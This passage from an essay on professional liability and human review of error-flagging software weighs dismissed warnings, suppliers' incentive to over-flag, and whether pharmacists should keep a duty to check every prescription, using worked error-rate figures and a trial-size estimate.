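A dismissed flag that turns out to be right is harder to defend, because the software may have recorded the warning, the time and the professional's response. In the pharmacy example, the tool raises 67 flags per thousand prescriptions, 49 of them false. A pharmacist who dismisses all the false flags and 5% of the correct ones dismisses about 50 and is right about 98% of the time. The patient's lawyer will show the court the one wrong dismissal, not the 49 correct ones. With hindsight, dismissing a warning that named the exact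 problem may look reckless.

This gives professionals a reason to write down why they disagree with a flag. If each note took a minute, the notes would take the pharmacist another 50 minutes per thousand prescriptions. They would also be useful outside lawsuits. In the Nairobi trial, for example, a short reason in the record might have changed the expert panel's view of some responses to red alerts.

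Fear of liability can also make people follow flags they believe to be wrong. Pharmacists reject more correct vials when software flags them, and the prospect of a lawsuit would make them reject even more. Article 14 requires that people be able to override a high-risk system, but it doesn't protect them from blame when they do.

Suppliers, by contrast, are tempted to make tools that flag almost everything, because such tools rarely miss an error and the supplier can then say that the professional was warned. The professional has to dismiss hundreds of false alarms and is held responsible for missing the real one. A court that considered only whether a warning had appeared would reward suppliers for flagging too much. It would be fairer to also consider how many flags the tool raised and how many were correct, since a warning among 50 false ones is much easier to overlook than one that appears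 once a month.

### For and against a duty to check everything

A duty to check every item protects clients from errors a tool can't detect, such as a missing authority in a legal brief or income that nobody reported. It also limits the damage when conditions change unnoticed. When the error rate in the pharmacy example rose from 2% to 10%, a flag-only check left 14.5 errors per thousand prescriptions, while a full check at the same level of attention would leave 6.5. The duty also keeps people in practice at checking, and it gives an employed pharmacist a reason to refuse when a manager wants prescriptions to go out faster than anyone can check them.

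The argument against a duty to check every item is that a rule can require a signature much more easily than it can require attention. If the pharmacist opens all 933 unflagged prescriptions and catches half of their errors, the work takes 933 minutes and prevents one error. If the pharmacist catches none, the full check is no safer than a flag-only check and takes more than five times as long. The signatures may even do harm, because managers and regulators could believe the safeguard still works and see no need for another. Reviewers at the software company approved twice as many changes without comment, which shows how people may respond when the work grows faster than the number of reviewers.

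In most regulated work, the duty seems the better starting point, because hardly anyone has measured what tools miss in everyday use. But its value depends on how attentively people check. A regulator that keeps the duty should therefore require employers to test how well people pay attention, for instance by planting errors, and to allow enough time for each check.

A regulator could also let a profession drop the duty to check every item for a particular tool once a trial had shown that flag-only checking was safe. The MASAI researchers, for example, accepted at most a 20% rise in interval cancers. In the pharmacy example, unaided checking leaves 4 errors per thousand prescriptions, so the same limit would allow 4.8. If flag-only checking leaves 2.9, a trial would need roughly 15,000 prescriptions in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that it stays within the limit. An average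 American community pharmacy fills that many in about 12 weeks. If flag-only checking were only as good as unaided checking, each group would need nearly 100,000. Either way, somebody would have to recheck every prescription in the trial carefully to find the errors that got through.
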